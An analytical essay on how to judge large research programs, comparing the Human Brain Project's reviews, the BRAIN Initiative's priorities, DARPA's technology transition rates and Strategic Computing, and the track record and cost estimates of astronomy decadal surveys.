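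Commercial results were modest for a program that politicians had hoped would help industry. The panel counted 12 granted patents and 12 start-ups. An EU exercise had identified 35 results that companies might be able to use, but only seven had clear potential to become sustainable businesses. Two of the project's best-known products, the brain-inspired computers SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, existed before it began. The project paid for the software that gave outside users access to them, and it helped develop their successors.

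The body of the assessment is more critical than its summary. The panel found that early work on cognition had produced no major breakthroughs and was poorly connected to the rest of the project. It called the research on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented" and wrote that few of the results had reached EBRAINS. Hospitals and researchers had made little use of a platform for sharing medical data. The consortium had not managed to form a strategic view of the many possible applications of robotics. Most of this criticism is missing from the summary and from EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, which describes the conclusion as "strongly positive".

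### Two verdicts on the same facts

Critics had used some of the same words a year earlier. Yves Frégnac, who had stayed in the project after attacking it in 2014, told Scientific American that its output was "fragmented and mosaic-like". Fred Wolf, a theorist who had left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project but didn't see one. David Hansel, who was never part of it, blamed the lack of a list of reasonable questions to answer. The neuroscientists Yong asked in 2019 struggled to name a major contribution by the project.

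The panel and the critics largely agree about what happened. Both accept that the project built a platform and a detailed atlas, published thousands of papers and left many of its parts unconnected. The panel also doesn't suggest that anyone simulated a whole human brain neuron by neuron. The project's whole-brain models, including those for epilepsy, use a few equations for each region instead of modelling its cells. The panel wrote that these models cannot yet represent processes such as cognition.

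The verdicts differ because the panel evaluated an infrastructure, while the critics asked whether the project had explained how the brain works. Even the panel wrote that understanding the brain remained a formidable challenge.

The critics' standards also changed. In 2014, Frégnac and Laurent complained that the project was becoming an expensive exercise in database management. Scientific American reported that by 2015 even prominent critics fully supported the project's plans for computing tools and shared data, but objected to presenting such a service as a way to understand the brain and to letting three people run it. John Ngai, the director of the rival BRAIN Initiative, later called EBRAINS a valuable tool. He also defended collecting data without a hypothesis when the steps towards a larger goal are uncertain.

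The Human Brain Project probably delivered a useful research service, but at a cost that nobody would have approved for that service alone. A funder in 2013 who assigned no value to the planned simulation and estimated only the worth of the databases and software would have made a better forecast than one who took the simulation goal seriously.

### Was the simulation a mistake or too early?

By the end of 2025, researchers had made real progress toward simulating a human brain, but that progress did not fit Markram's plan very well. If they had simulated one soon after 2019, he would have been wrong mainly about timing.

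Computing power turned out to be the easier part of simulating a brain. In 2024 a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation with up to 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, running on about 14,000 graphics processors. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The neurons in the Shanghai model are much simpler than real ones, and its connections are estimated from brain scans. The mouse model has more realistic neurons, but its builders also had to infer most of the wiring.

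The best case for simulation comes from a much smaller brain, that of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 a large consortium published its wiring diagram. Other researchers built a simple computer model from the diagram, used the model to predict which neurons control feeding and grooming, and confirmed many of the predictions in living flies. The model left out nearly all of the molecular detail that Markram thought essential, but it used a measured map of the connections.

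Frégnac and Laurent had pointed out in 2014 that no such map existed to guide the project's simulations, and no precise hypotheses existed for them to test. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who has written about brain models, made a related argument to Yong. She agreed that a faithful simulation would be valuable for testing ideas about the brain, but said researchers would need to know most of the answers already to build one.

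The aim was partly too early, because nobody had the wiring data, and nobody has it for human brains even now. The expectation that a large enough simulation would itself produce understanding was also mistaken. Supercomputers now run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but neuroscientists still can't explain how people think. The fly research suggests it is better to measure the connections first and then build the simplest model that answers a particular question. Several experts made that criticism in 2013, and it didn't require knowing how later research would turn out.

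### The BRAIN Initiative's plans and results

The BRAIN Initiative also began amid complaints that its goals were vague and would take money from other research. Its planners spent a year consulting neuroscientists before they settled on directions. The 2014 plan had seven priorities:

1. Identify the brain's cell types and find ways to study each one.
2. Map the brain's wiring, from single connections to the whole organ.
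3. Record the activity of many neurons at once.
4. Change that activity precisely, to find out what it causes.
5. Develop theory and methods of data analysis.
6. Create technologies for studying and treating the human brain.
7. Combine all of this to explain thought, emotion, perception and action.

Reviewers can count cell types, connections and recorded neurons, but they can't measure progress towards the seventh priority by counting, so they will tend to find the most success where the goals are easiest to measure.

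NIH assigned the mid-course review, which appeared in 2019, to a working group of its director's advisory committee. The group, mostly university neuroscientists, kept all seven priorities and proposed some larger projects within them, including an atlas of human brain cells and a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain. Because the priorities stayed the same, reviewers can still compare later results with the original plan, which is harder to do for the Human Brain Project.

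The clearest success is the catalogue of cell types. In October 2023 researchers published a first draft for the human brain, with more than 3,000 types, and two months later an atlas of the whole mouse brain, with about 5,300. These counts are provisional because they depend on how finely researchers divide cells by the genes the cells use. But in 2014 no mammal's whole brain had been catalogued this way, and the program had named the catalogue as a priority and paid for much of the work.

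Wiring maps have advanced quickly from a low base. BRAIN was one of several funders of the fruit fly wiring diagram. In April 2025 a team funded by BRAIN and a US intelligence research agency published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 80,000 neurons and about 500 million connections. That is roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse brain, which is itself less than a two-thousandth the size of a human brain.

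Progress in recording is just as real but harder to credit to BRAIN, and an expert panel can only estimate the program's share. The most widely used new device is Neuropixels, a probe thinner than a hair that can record from hundreds of neurons at once. Private foundations and institutes paid for the first version, and BRAIN supported later development. In 2025 a group of laboratories with several funders, including NIH, published recordings of more than 600,000 neurons from 139 mice performing the same task, which neuroscientists could not have done in 2013.

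Treatments have come furthest where doctors already used electrical implants. In a BRAIN-funded study published in 2023, ten people with severe depression received deep brain stimulation, which delivers small currents through electrodes implanted in the brain. Nine improved substantially within six months, and the researchers found a signal in the brain recordings that tracked their recovery. Pipa and colleagues cite this study as a sign of where the Human Brain Project's maps might one day be useful, but note that the study had no connection to the project. BRAIN also funded early trials of Parkinson's implants that adjust the current to the patient's brain activity. US regulators approved a commercial system of this kind in February 2025.

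These gains help some patients, but they improve an existing therapy, and the new atlases and wiring maps contributed little to them. The 2014 plan's forecast of treatments in the longer term could still come true, but the "cures" that Francis Collins mentioned have not arrived.

When NIH published its four innovation domains in August 2025, the BRAIN Initiative's budget was less than half of what it had been in 2023. Congress had scheduled most of that drop in 2016, when it passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which set aside a different amount for BRAIN each year. The amount peaked at $450 million in 2023 and fell to $172 million in 2024 and $91 million in 2025, while the program's regular funding stayed at about $230 million. Congress could have made up the difference and chose not to, so the cuts show that the program lacked the political support to replace the money, but they are very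 weak evidence about whether it had picked the right research.

### Three questions to ask of an expert review

The Commission picked the jury that selected the Human Brain Project, the unnamed panel that reviewed it in its second year and the panel that assessed it at the end. The most critical review came from the mediation committee, which the project's own board had set up, so who convened a review does not fully explain how critical it was. The committee's membership probably mattered more. It included people from outside the project, and at least one of them, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter. Someone who has publicly opposed a project may judge it too harshly, but a panel with no such member may never hear the strongest objections, especially if its evidence comes mainly from the people under review.

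It also matters which version of the goals the reviewers used. The safest method is to copy the aims and dates from the document the funder had when it made the decision, and grade those first. Reviewers can then grade the revised goals separately. The first grade measures the choice of direction, and the second measures how well the managers recovered from it. For the Human Brain Project, the first grade would be poor and the second fairly good.

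It also matters whether the review could have recorded a failure. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the call in June and had awarded the money by January 2024. The final panel finished its work six months later, so its findings could not have affected that grant. The panel also had no stated threshold for failure, such as a minimum number of outside users. With more than 3,000 publications to choose from, any competent panel could have filled a report with achievements. The epilepsy trial is much harder to pass. Jirsa and his colleagues designed it to test whether patients do better when surgeons use the models. If patients do no better, the method will have failed that test, however many people use the software.

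## Counting successes from a full list of starts: DARPA programs

Estimating how often DARPA's programs succeed requires a full list of the programs it started. The agency's admirers often cite stealth aircraft and the internet, which grew out of a network DARPA started in 1969. Both were great successes, but they don't show how many other programs failed. An agency with six great successes has a success rate of 10% if it started 60 programs, but only 0.1% if it started 6,000.

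Reviewers working from a full list of starts also have less freedom than the panels that assessed the brain programs, because they must judge every program and can't just describe the best ones. They still have to decide what counts as success. For DARPA, they usually ask whether a technology made the *transition* from the agency to a military or commercial user, which measures uptake.

### Eighteen programs from 1991

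Around 2000, Congress was concerned that the Pentagon was bad at putting new technology to use, according to the Department of Defense. DARPA paid the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a nonprofit research group, to examine the agency's record. The institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) lists 124 unclassified products that moved from DARPA to the armed forces over forty years, or about three a year. The researchers rated six "disruptive", meaning they had dramatically changed how the military operates. These were the internet, stealth, the computer workstation, large phased-array radars, a network of combat simulators and a long-range Army missile.

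The researchers couldn't turn this list into a success rate, because they didn't know how many programs DARPA had run in those forty years. So they also traced the outcomes of 18 programs that DARPA had begun in fiscal year 1991. By 2001, 12 of the 18 (67%) had transitioned a product.

A product counted if it had become part of a military system in use or a major one under development. DARPA's role had to be substantial, but the researchers did not try to divide the credit between DARPA and others who had worked on the product. Most of the products from the 1990s had gone straight from DARPA's contractor to a military purchasing office. About 30% had gone first to a company that spent its own money on them, and the other 10% to a military laboratory for more development.

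Nine of the 18 programs seemed especially likely to transition. Five aimed mainly to insert a technology into a military system, and four were consortia in which industry shared the cost.

| Outcome | Programs | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, all programs | 12 of 18 | 67% | 41% to 87% |
| Transition, insertion programs and consortia | 7 of 9 | 78% | 40% to 97% |
| Transition, other programs | 5 of 9 | 56% | 21% to 86% |
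| Transition with "very significant" impact, all programs | 4 of 18 | 22% | 6% to 48% |

The intervals are wide because they are based on only 18 programs. If DARPA's true transition rate were 41%, a group of 18 would produce 12 or more transitions only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 87%, 12 or fewer would be equally rare. Any rate in between fits the result reasonably well. The calculation also treats the 18 programs as a random sample of DARPA's work, although they all began in the same year, so the real uncertainty is larger.

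The Potomac Institute suggested that companies sharing the cost of a consortium might avoid risky projects. That is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it, because two groups of nine would differ by at least two transitions about 62% of the time even if the type of program made no difference.

### Why 67% is probably too flattering

The high rate surprised the researchers. They suggested that the 1991 programs might have been unusually easy to transition, or that they themselves had searched harder for transitions from that year than from any other. Their earlier list of products from the 1990s had included only half of the ones they later found from the 1991 programs. If other years are similar, DARPA has far more transitions than anyone has recorded, and the figure of 124 is much too low. But researchers who search that hard may also accept some weak cases.

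The low impact of the successes supports the first explanation. The researchers rated each product's usefulness to the military from 1 to 3, and acknowledged that the ratings were subjective. Eight of the 12 products from the 1991 programs got the lowest rating, "significant", which meant only that the product had transitioned. The other four got the middle rating, for a widespread or important use. The 12 products averaged 1.33, compared with 1.52 for all products from the 1990s and 1.7 for the agency's whole history. For a funder who wants important results, 4 of 18 is a more relevant success rate than 12 of 18.

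None of the 18 programs produced a disruptive technology. This is weak evidence about how often DARPA programs do, because even if one in ten led to something like the internet, a group of 18 would include none about 15% of the time. Ten years may also be too short to judge. In 1979 the network that became the internet still connected mainly universities, research centres and military sites. The institute suggested that tiny mechanical devices on chips, very small satellites and tiny robots from the 1990s might yet become disruptive. The chip devices now serve as motion sensors in almost every phone.

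The list of starts may not be complete either. The institute describes the 18 in one place as the new programs it identified from that year, and in another as a cross-section selected without bias towards success or failure. It also found that DARPA kept poor records and that its program managers changed often. Programs that DARPA dropped after a few months would probably be the easiest to miss ten years later, and leaving them out would raise the success rate.

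To judge whether 67% was good, the Potomac Institute compared it with success rates from a study of new commercial products. In that study, one raw idea in 3,000 became a commercial success, compared with 11% of projects that had become significant developments, 25% of major developments and 59% of products that had reached the market. The institute placed DARPA's programs between significant and major developments, and so expected a rate of 18% to 25%.

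That comparison favours DARPA, because a company's product counts as a success only if it sells well enough, while a DARPA product only had to enter a military system, possibly an unfinished one. But the commercial figures also show how much a success rate depends on where the count begins. DARPA's program managers had already rejected many ideas before starting the 18 programs. Counting from every proposal would give a much lower rate, so 67% is a suitable base rate only for programs that have been through similar screening.

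The institute studied one other group of projects with a known number of starts. The Technology Reinvestment Project was a DARPA program of the 1990s that shared costs with companies to develop products for both military and civilian use. The institute reviewed 112 of the program's projects in another study paid for by DARPA. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that 33% of them had already reached the market and that the institute expected another 61% to do so soon. Adding the two figures gives a success rate of 94%, but most of that is a forecast.

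### An audit that could not produce a rate

Fourteen years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to check a much larger group, the 150 programs that DARPA completed successfully between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO concluded that DARPA had had some success with transition, but it could not calculate a reliable rate because DARPA defined and recorded outcomes inconsistently. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), GAO reclassified one program from "follow-on development" to "nontransition" because its funding had ended.

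The 150 programs did not include those DARPA had stopped early, so even perfect records would not have given a success rate for everything it began. In 2001, the Potomac Institute urged DARPA to track its transitions better, but also said there might be "method in this madness", since Congress had misread such numbers before and often expected more than DARPA's history supported. If DARPA expected Congress to punish a low success rate, it had a reason not to calculate one.

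GAO then drew a random sample of ten programs and looked for what had helped them to transition. It named four factors:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- active cooperation with likely users
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered the first two the most important. They were also generally visible when a program started, so a funder could use them to choose between proposals. The other two became apparent only after work had begun.

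Random selection kept anyone from picking convenient examples, but ten programs are too few to show what causes transition. Suppose five had transitioned and five had not, and demand was strong in four of the successes and two of the failures. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The auditors also compared four factors, which gave them several opportunities to find a pattern that wasn't real.

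Some problems would remain even with a larger sample. The auditors knew how the programs had ended when they looked for factors, and it is easier to recognise demand for a technology after someone has adopted it. Programs with eager customers may also attempt easier tasks, which would explain much of their success. The fourth factor, achieving technical goals, explains very little because it means only that the technology worked. Demand and DARPA's lasting interest are still sensible things for a funder to ask about, but we can't tell from GAO's evidence how much they raise the odds of success.

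GAO recommended regular reviews of each program's transition plans, more training for program managers and wider sharing of technical data. The Defense Department partly agreed with the first two recommendations but declined to act on any of them. Stephen Welby, the department's head of research, called transition a "key focus" at DARPA and said that a special office already helped program managers with it. GAO, however, had concluded that DARPA made transition secondary to creating radically new technology. It eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

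DARPA's position is easy to defend if its leaders are pursuing rare, very large successes, because a program manager whose reviewers grade every project on transition will tend to choose safer projects. But then DARPA's supporters can't also cite a high transition rate as evidence that the agency chooses projects well.

### What transition misses

A program can easily raise its transition rate by starting with technology that is nearly finished. In 2013 GAO reviewed Defense Department programs created to speed technology to users, most of which choose fairly mature work. These programs reported that, on average, more than 70% of their projects had transitioned. In 2015 GAO found that 22 of 44 completed projects in another such program had transitioned. DARPA's 67% falls between these figures, but the rates alone don't show how good each program was at choosing research. Comparing DARPA with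 programs that choose mature technology is more apt than it first seems, because at least 11 of the 12 successful products from 1991 had been demonstrated as working prototypes by the time they left DARPA.

A product can also be widely used without doing much good. The Potomac Institute counted the programming language Ada among DARPA's successful large developments, while noting that many people thought it "a very bad idea". The Pentagon required Ada for much of its software for years, so Ada's wide use is weak evidence that programmers were better off with it.

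DARPA's added value is even harder to judge. The institute asked in a footnote whether the internet would have arrived a little later without DARPA, but did not try to answer. That would require a comparison group, which even a complete list of DARPA's own programs doesn't provide. Economists have tried to find one for ARPA-E, the related energy agency.

### A billion-dollar plan for machine intelligence

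DARPA usually runs many separate programs, but in October 1983 it published *Strategic Computing*, a single plan for several fields of computing. The agency proposed to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason, and to put them to military use. It expected the first five years to cost about $600 million. The historian Roland's book, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002), put the total from 1983 to 1993 at just over $1 billion.

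The two men most responsible for the plan disagreed about whether it should promise specific products. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought progress was too unpredictable to schedule. He wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software, then see what people could do with them. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the money from Congress and believed he needed to offer specific military products with dates. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn eventually gave way. The plan included both his broad research and three products chosen to show how that research could be used.

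Each product set requirements for AI software, which in turn set requirements for computers and chips. The autonomous land vehicle, for example, was meant to scout enemy territory without a driver, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers could run 30 to 40 million. The vehicle would also need an expert system to navigate, which is a program that applies if-then rules taken from human experts. DARPA wanted this system to hold 6,500 rules and apply rules 7,000 times a second, when existing expert systems could do so 50 to 100 times a second. All this had to fit in the vehicle, weigh no more than 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power.

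| Part of the plan | Aim in 1983 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Drive up to 50 km across country by itself | It passed early road tests and made one extended cross-country drive; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Advise a combat pilot in real time | It worked in a simulator but never entered service |
| Battle management | Help naval commanders to plan | The Navy used two planning systems |
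| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office, 500 in a noisy place | Researchers met or exceeded the goals |
| Expert systems | General software for many tasks | Only custom-built systems worked well |
| Computer vision | Recognise roads, obstacles and landmarks at speed | Researchers fell well short |

The land vehicle shows how a program can meet its milestones and still go wrong. Clinton Kelly, who helped set its targets, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and, he later recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

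DARPA then brought the first demonstration forward by six months, to May 1985. The contractor, Martin Marietta, used mostly standard equipment, and its vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. It passed a harder test that November, and in 1986 it reached 20 kilometres an hour on a longer track. But small changes in light and shadow could confuse it, and the engineers spent months preparing for each demonstration. In one demonstration, they used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the test road but not in a parking lot.

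In late 1987 Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told a DARPA review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". He thought Martin Marietta was looking for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration when it should have been testing the program's new research. DARPA dropped the milestones and a few months later cancelled the vehicle, which the Army, its intended customer, had never asked for.

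The project's research turned out better than its vehicle. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the project with the next major advance in getting robots to drive themselves outdoors. DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to build smaller test vehicles called NavLab, starting with $1.2 million for the first two. The university's researchers had no yearly demonstrations to pass and could try slow, unproven methods. One of them, graduate student Dean Pomerleau, trained a neural network to steer from pictures of roads. The network learned from examples, whereas DARPA had planned to use an expert system for navigation. By 1990 Pomerleau was ready to drive on the Pennsylvania Turnpike, and in 1995 a later NavLab steered itself for 98% of a trip from Washington to San Diego.

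The Air Force was keen to have the pilot's associate, but its interest was not enough to make the program succeed. In a 1988 simulation the system handled a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack, but it took three hours to do half an hour's worth of computing. Faster computers were on their way, but the system's separate expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and it could not recognise certain manoeuvres. Two Air Force officers who worked on the program wrote in 1991 that it "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".

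Battle management had an equally eager customer and an easier task. The Navy let the developers install a test system next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and feed it the same data the commanders received. Officers tried the system and told the developers what to fix. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 it could finish in 90 minutes some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours. The three products fit GAO's emphasis on demand fairly well, since the one nobody wanted was dropped first, but the pilot's associate shows that demand isn't enough when the necessary technology doesn't exist.

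The planners were poor judges of which parts of AI would advance fastest. Roland calls expert systems and vision the most promising technologies at the outset and the greatest disappointments by the end, while speech recognition and software for understanding written language did as well as planned or better. Perhaps the most valuable product was DART, a late addition to the original three, which helped the military schedule transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland repeats a claim that DART was worth more than everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but he gives no calculation, so the claim is hard to check.

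DARPA also paid for computers that use thousands of processors at once, when many experts doubted that such machines had a future. The machines worked but were very hard to program, and Thinking Machines, the company that made the best-known one, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Today's AI systems are neural networks running on highly parallel chips, so DARPA was right that parallel computing would matter for machine intelligence, but wrong about the software and much too early. It is less clear how much the program sped up modern AI, since the chips grew mainly out of graphics processors for video games.

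Many members of Congress had supported the program because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation project, which also aimed to build intelligent computers. The US lead in AI and software grew over the decade. But Roland notes that even some of the program's supporters thought Japan had taken the wrong approach from the start, so the US might have kept its lead without spending the money.

The original plan did not guide the work for long. Kahn and Cooper both left DARPA in 1985, and Roland counts at least eight attempts to find a way of managing the program, none fully successful. By the early 1990s its managers had given up on machine intelligence and were instead trying to build a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. Researchers reached that goal, though with money from several agencies. Roland writes that hardly anyone noticed when Strategic Computing ended in June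 1993.

The program failed at its original purpose, as Roland says. Under the Potomac Institute's rule for the 1991 programs, Strategic Computing would have counted as a success because the Navy used its planning systems. Roland also guesses that DARPA "may fail on 85 percent of its attempts", which seems to contradict the 67% success rate the institute found. His guess isn't based on a list of programs, so it should carry less weight than the institute's count. But both could be roughly right if most DARPA programs produce something that somebody uses and few achieve what their planners set out to do.

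## Comparing ranked priorities with what was built and discovered: the decadal surveys

The committees that write decadal surveys rank their choices and publish them in advance, so anyone can compare those choices with what the agencies later built and what astronomers found with it. By contrast, the Potomac Institute had to piece together, ten years later, what DARPA had started in 1991. Astronomers have been producing decadal surveys for long enough that even slow projects have succeeded or failed.

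### How a survey works

NASA and other agencies pay the National Academies to run each survey and agree on its terms with them. The Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) reviews the four most recent surveys at the time and describes the usual steps. The Academies appoint a committee of about 20 scientists and engineers, along with panels for particular subjects or kinds of telescope. Researchers submit white papers, which are short documents that argue for a question or a project. Each panel ranks the projects in its area, and outside engineers estimate what the large ones would cost. The main committee then merges the results into one program for the whole field, and independent reviewers check the report. The process takes about two years.

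The committee then disbands, but a 2005 law requires a midterm review of the agencies' progress. A later law requires NASA to take the current surveys into account when it asks Congress for money.

The 1991 astronomy survey is old enough to follow from start to finish. Its chair, the astrophysicist John Bahcall, described it in *Prioritizing Science* (1997). His committee of 15 set up 15 panels with about 300 members and studied roughly ten times as many projects as it endorsed. After three straw votes, the committee asked Bahcall to draft a ranking on the night before the final vote. The next day its members suggested changes in turn, then adopted the list unanimously. Colleagues had warned Bahcall to expect tense bargaining. He saw none, and he thought this was because the committee judged only the science and ignored politics.

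The members also ranked space and ground projects together, grouping them only by size. Agency officials had objected, fearing that their favourites would have to wait for slower projects at another agency. Bahcall wrote that, as far as he knew, this never happened.

### The 1991 list, 35 years later

When Bahcall reported on the list in 1997, all four large programs were in development or under construction, and agencies had begun the top three moderate ones. Budget cuts had ended the two lowest-ranked.

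| Program, in order of rank | Bahcall's report in 1997 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | | |
| Infrared space telescope (SIRTF) | In development | Observed from 2003 to 2020 as the Spitzer Space Telescope |
| Infrared 8-metre telescope | Under construction | Opened in 1999 as Gemini North, in Hawaii |
| Millimeter Array | In development | Became part of ALMA, an international radio observatory in Chile that opened in 2013 |
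| Southern 8-metre telescope | Under construction | Opened in 2002 as Gemini South, in Chile |
| **Moderate** | | |
| Adaptive optics | Begun | Standard on the largest telescopes |
| FUSE ultraviolet satellite | Begun | Observed from 1999 to 2007 |
| SOFIA airborne telescope | Begun | Observed from 2010 to 2022 |
| More frequent small satellites | Moderate success | NASA still launches them |
| Linked optical and infrared telescopes | Moderate success | One array still works in California; NASA stopped funding another in Hawaii in 2012 |
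| Shared 4-metre telescopes | Moderate success | University groups built several |
| Satellite to measure star positions (AIM) | Moderate success | NASA cancelled its successor in 2010 |
| Fly's Eye cosmic-ray detector | Effectively achieved | Observed until 2006 |
| Large solar telescope (LEST) | Dropped | Never built |
| Extension of the Very Large Array | Dropped | Never built |

Bahcall was evaluating his own committee's work, and in 1997 he could count a project as a success when it had barely started. Even so, his report has held up well. Of the 14 ranked programs, 11 (79%) eventually went ahead in some form, and only the satellite for measuring star positions did worse than he suggested. The three that did not go ahead were all among the four lowest-ranked moderate programs, so rank was a good predictor of whether a program would go ahead.

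The plan was meant for the 1990s, but the agencies opened only one of the four large programs in that decade, and ALMA opened 22 years after the survey. Bahcall also listed three examples of small programs without ranking them, and all three went ahead. One was a satellite, launched in 2001, that helped establish the age of the universe as about 13.8 billion years.

SOFIA, the third-ranked moderate program, shows why "begun" is a weak measure of success. It was a telescope in a modified Boeing 747 that flew above most of the water vapour that blocks infrared light. It made its first observations 19 years after the survey and cost about $85 million a year to run, nearly as much as the Hubble Space Telescope. The 2021 survey judged that SOFIA produced too little science for the money and recommended closing it. NASA and its German partner closed it in 2022.

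### Funding is not proof of a good choice

A survey committee helps bring about what it recommends, so a rate of 79% is less impressive than it would be for a forecast. Most of the Japanese experts who predicted new technologies could do little to make them arrive. Bahcall visited Congress and the agencies for years to argue for projects on his list, and he believed the visits had helped SIRTF, SOFIA, the Millimeter Array and adaptive optics. He wrote that officials received him warmly because the report was known for expressing a consensus among astronomers.

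An endorsement can also protect a project for years. A speaker at a 2012 workshop called the surveys a "sword and shield", a phrase the National Academies repeat approvingly. The 2010 survey's top large space project, now the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, needed that protection. President Trump tried several times to cancel it, then phoned NASA's press conference after its launch on August 30, 2026 to congratulate the agency (Rabie, 2026, *Trump Repeatedly Tried to Cancel the Roman Space Telescope*).

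If agencies always followed the list, even a committee that ranked projects at random would have a perfect record. To judge whether the 1991 committee chose well, we would need to know what the nine-tenths of proposals it rejected would have produced. Bahcall thought another expert committee would have chosen much the same projects after a year of study. Nobody has tested this by giving two committees the same proposals, and even if they agreed, both might have made the same mistakes.

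The results of the chosen projects are better evidence, and many are excellent. One of these projects was adaptive optics, which uses a flexible mirror to cancel the blurring caused by the atmosphere. Two teams used it to track stars around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and their leaders shared half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. But European astronomers already had a working system in 1989, two years before the survey, so the technology would have spread without the survey. The survey probably just brought it to American telescopes sooner, partly by encouraging the US military to declassify its own research.

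Earlier committees also underrated at least one important project. The 1972 survey left the future Hubble telescope out of its top four priorities, and a House subcommittee cited this in 1974 when it cut the telescope's planning money. Bahcall and the astronomer Lyman Spitzer then persuaded the survey's members to declare the telescope the leading priority in space astronomy.

### The price of the Webb telescope

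The 2001 survey's top priority was a large infrared space telescope to follow Hubble, later named the James Webb Space Telescope. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *The Next Great Observatory* (2011) lists the estimates up to that year, and GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) gives the last estimate before launch.

| Year of estimate | Cost | Planned launch |
|---|---|---|
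| 1997 | $0.5 billion | 2007 |
| 2001 (the survey) | $1 billion | 2007 or 2008 |
| 2002 | $2.5 billion | 2010 |
| 2005 | $4.5 billion | Two years later than before |
| 2008 | $5 billion | June 2014 |
| 2011 | $8.8 billion | October 2018 |
| 2021 | $9.7 billion | October 2021 |

Webb launched on December 25, 2021, about 14 years late and at almost ten times the survey's cost estimate. Inflation would have raised $1 billion in 2001 to only about $1.5 billion by then. Engineers had also reduced the mirror from 8 metres to 6.5. GAO put the cost growth at 95%, but that figure understates the survey's error because GAO counted from the budget NASA formally adopted in 2008 and 2009, after most of the early increases.

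A panel that investigated in 2010 blamed bad budgeting and management, and found the technical work sound. Managers had too little money in reserve, so they kept postponing work, which made it more expensive. Space.com's *NASA's Webb Space Telescope Mired By Budget Woes From the Start* reports that the panelists also thought the project had been underpriced from the beginning. Better management could therefore have saved a lot of money, but the project would still have cost far more than $1 billion.

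In July 2011 a House subcommittee proposed to give Webb no money, but Congress kept funding it. NASA had asked the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space projects, to look for alternatives. According to the House committee, the corporation found none that could meet the same scientific requirements sooner or for less money. But those requirements came from the decadal survey, so the search would have ruled out a cheaper telescope that did different but equally valuable science.

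Webb left less money for other projects. Aerospace America reported that in fiscal year 2013 NASA spent more on Webb than on all its other astrophysics combined. Constellation-X, a group of X-ray telescopes ranked second among large space missions in 2001, never flew. According to the National Academies, by 2015 agencies had started only the highest priorities of the 2010 astronomy survey, because of the recession and Webb.

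The wrong cost estimate also undermines the 2001 ranking. The National Academies write that every committee's ranking has depended on what the missions could do and what they would cost. The 2001 committee chose the Webb telescope at an estimated $1 billion, and might have chosen differently if it had known that Webb would cost nearly $10 billion and crowd out others. Webb has been a great scientific success, and many astronomers would probably still have picked it at the full price, but the committee never had to decide whether to do so.

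### Independent estimates and their limits

In 2008 Congress began requiring independent cost estimates for the missions that surveys consider. The Aerospace Corporation makes these estimates by comparing one possible design with similar past missions and adding money for the usual weight growth and delays. This gives the committee a figure to compare with the one from the project's supporters.

The first astronomy survey to use the method, in 2010, estimated that the Roman telescope would cost $1.6 billion. It cost about $4 billion. Much of the increase came from later design changes. NASA adopted a bigger mirror donated by a US spy agency and added an instrument for photographing planets around other stars. In 2011 the planetary survey received an estimate of $4.7 billion for a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, and its committee asked for a much cheaper mission. The redesigned spacecraft,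 Europa Clipper, launched in 2024 at a total cost of about $5 billion.

These two cases suggest that independent estimates are an improvement, since the Europa figure was about right and the Roman figure was off by a factor of 2.5, compared with almost ten for Webb. Two missions are too few to establish a typical error, though, and an estimate for one design doesn't cover later changes to it. The National Academies describe the estimates as most useful for checking that a proposal is reasonable. They suggest making rough estimates, accurate to a factor of two or three, for nearly all the candidates early on, and detailed ones only for the finalists.

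The 2015 review also found that nearly all surveys had recommended more than agencies could begin in ten years. One reason was that committees feared planning for a bad budget would lead to their getting one. The reviewers recommended planning around the long-term average, with versions for better and worse years, since science budgets can easily change by 20% within a few years.

The reviewers also wanted committees to write decision rules, which set out in advance what an agency should cut first. Under the three rules in the 2013 survey of solar and space physics, if money ran short, NASA should first shrink or delay large missions, then give up a planned increase in small ones, and finally postpone extra money for research grants. By 2015 NASA had reached the third rule. For very expensive missions, the reviewers wanted the rules to include cancellation, because agencies are reluctant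 to stop a large project once it has started.

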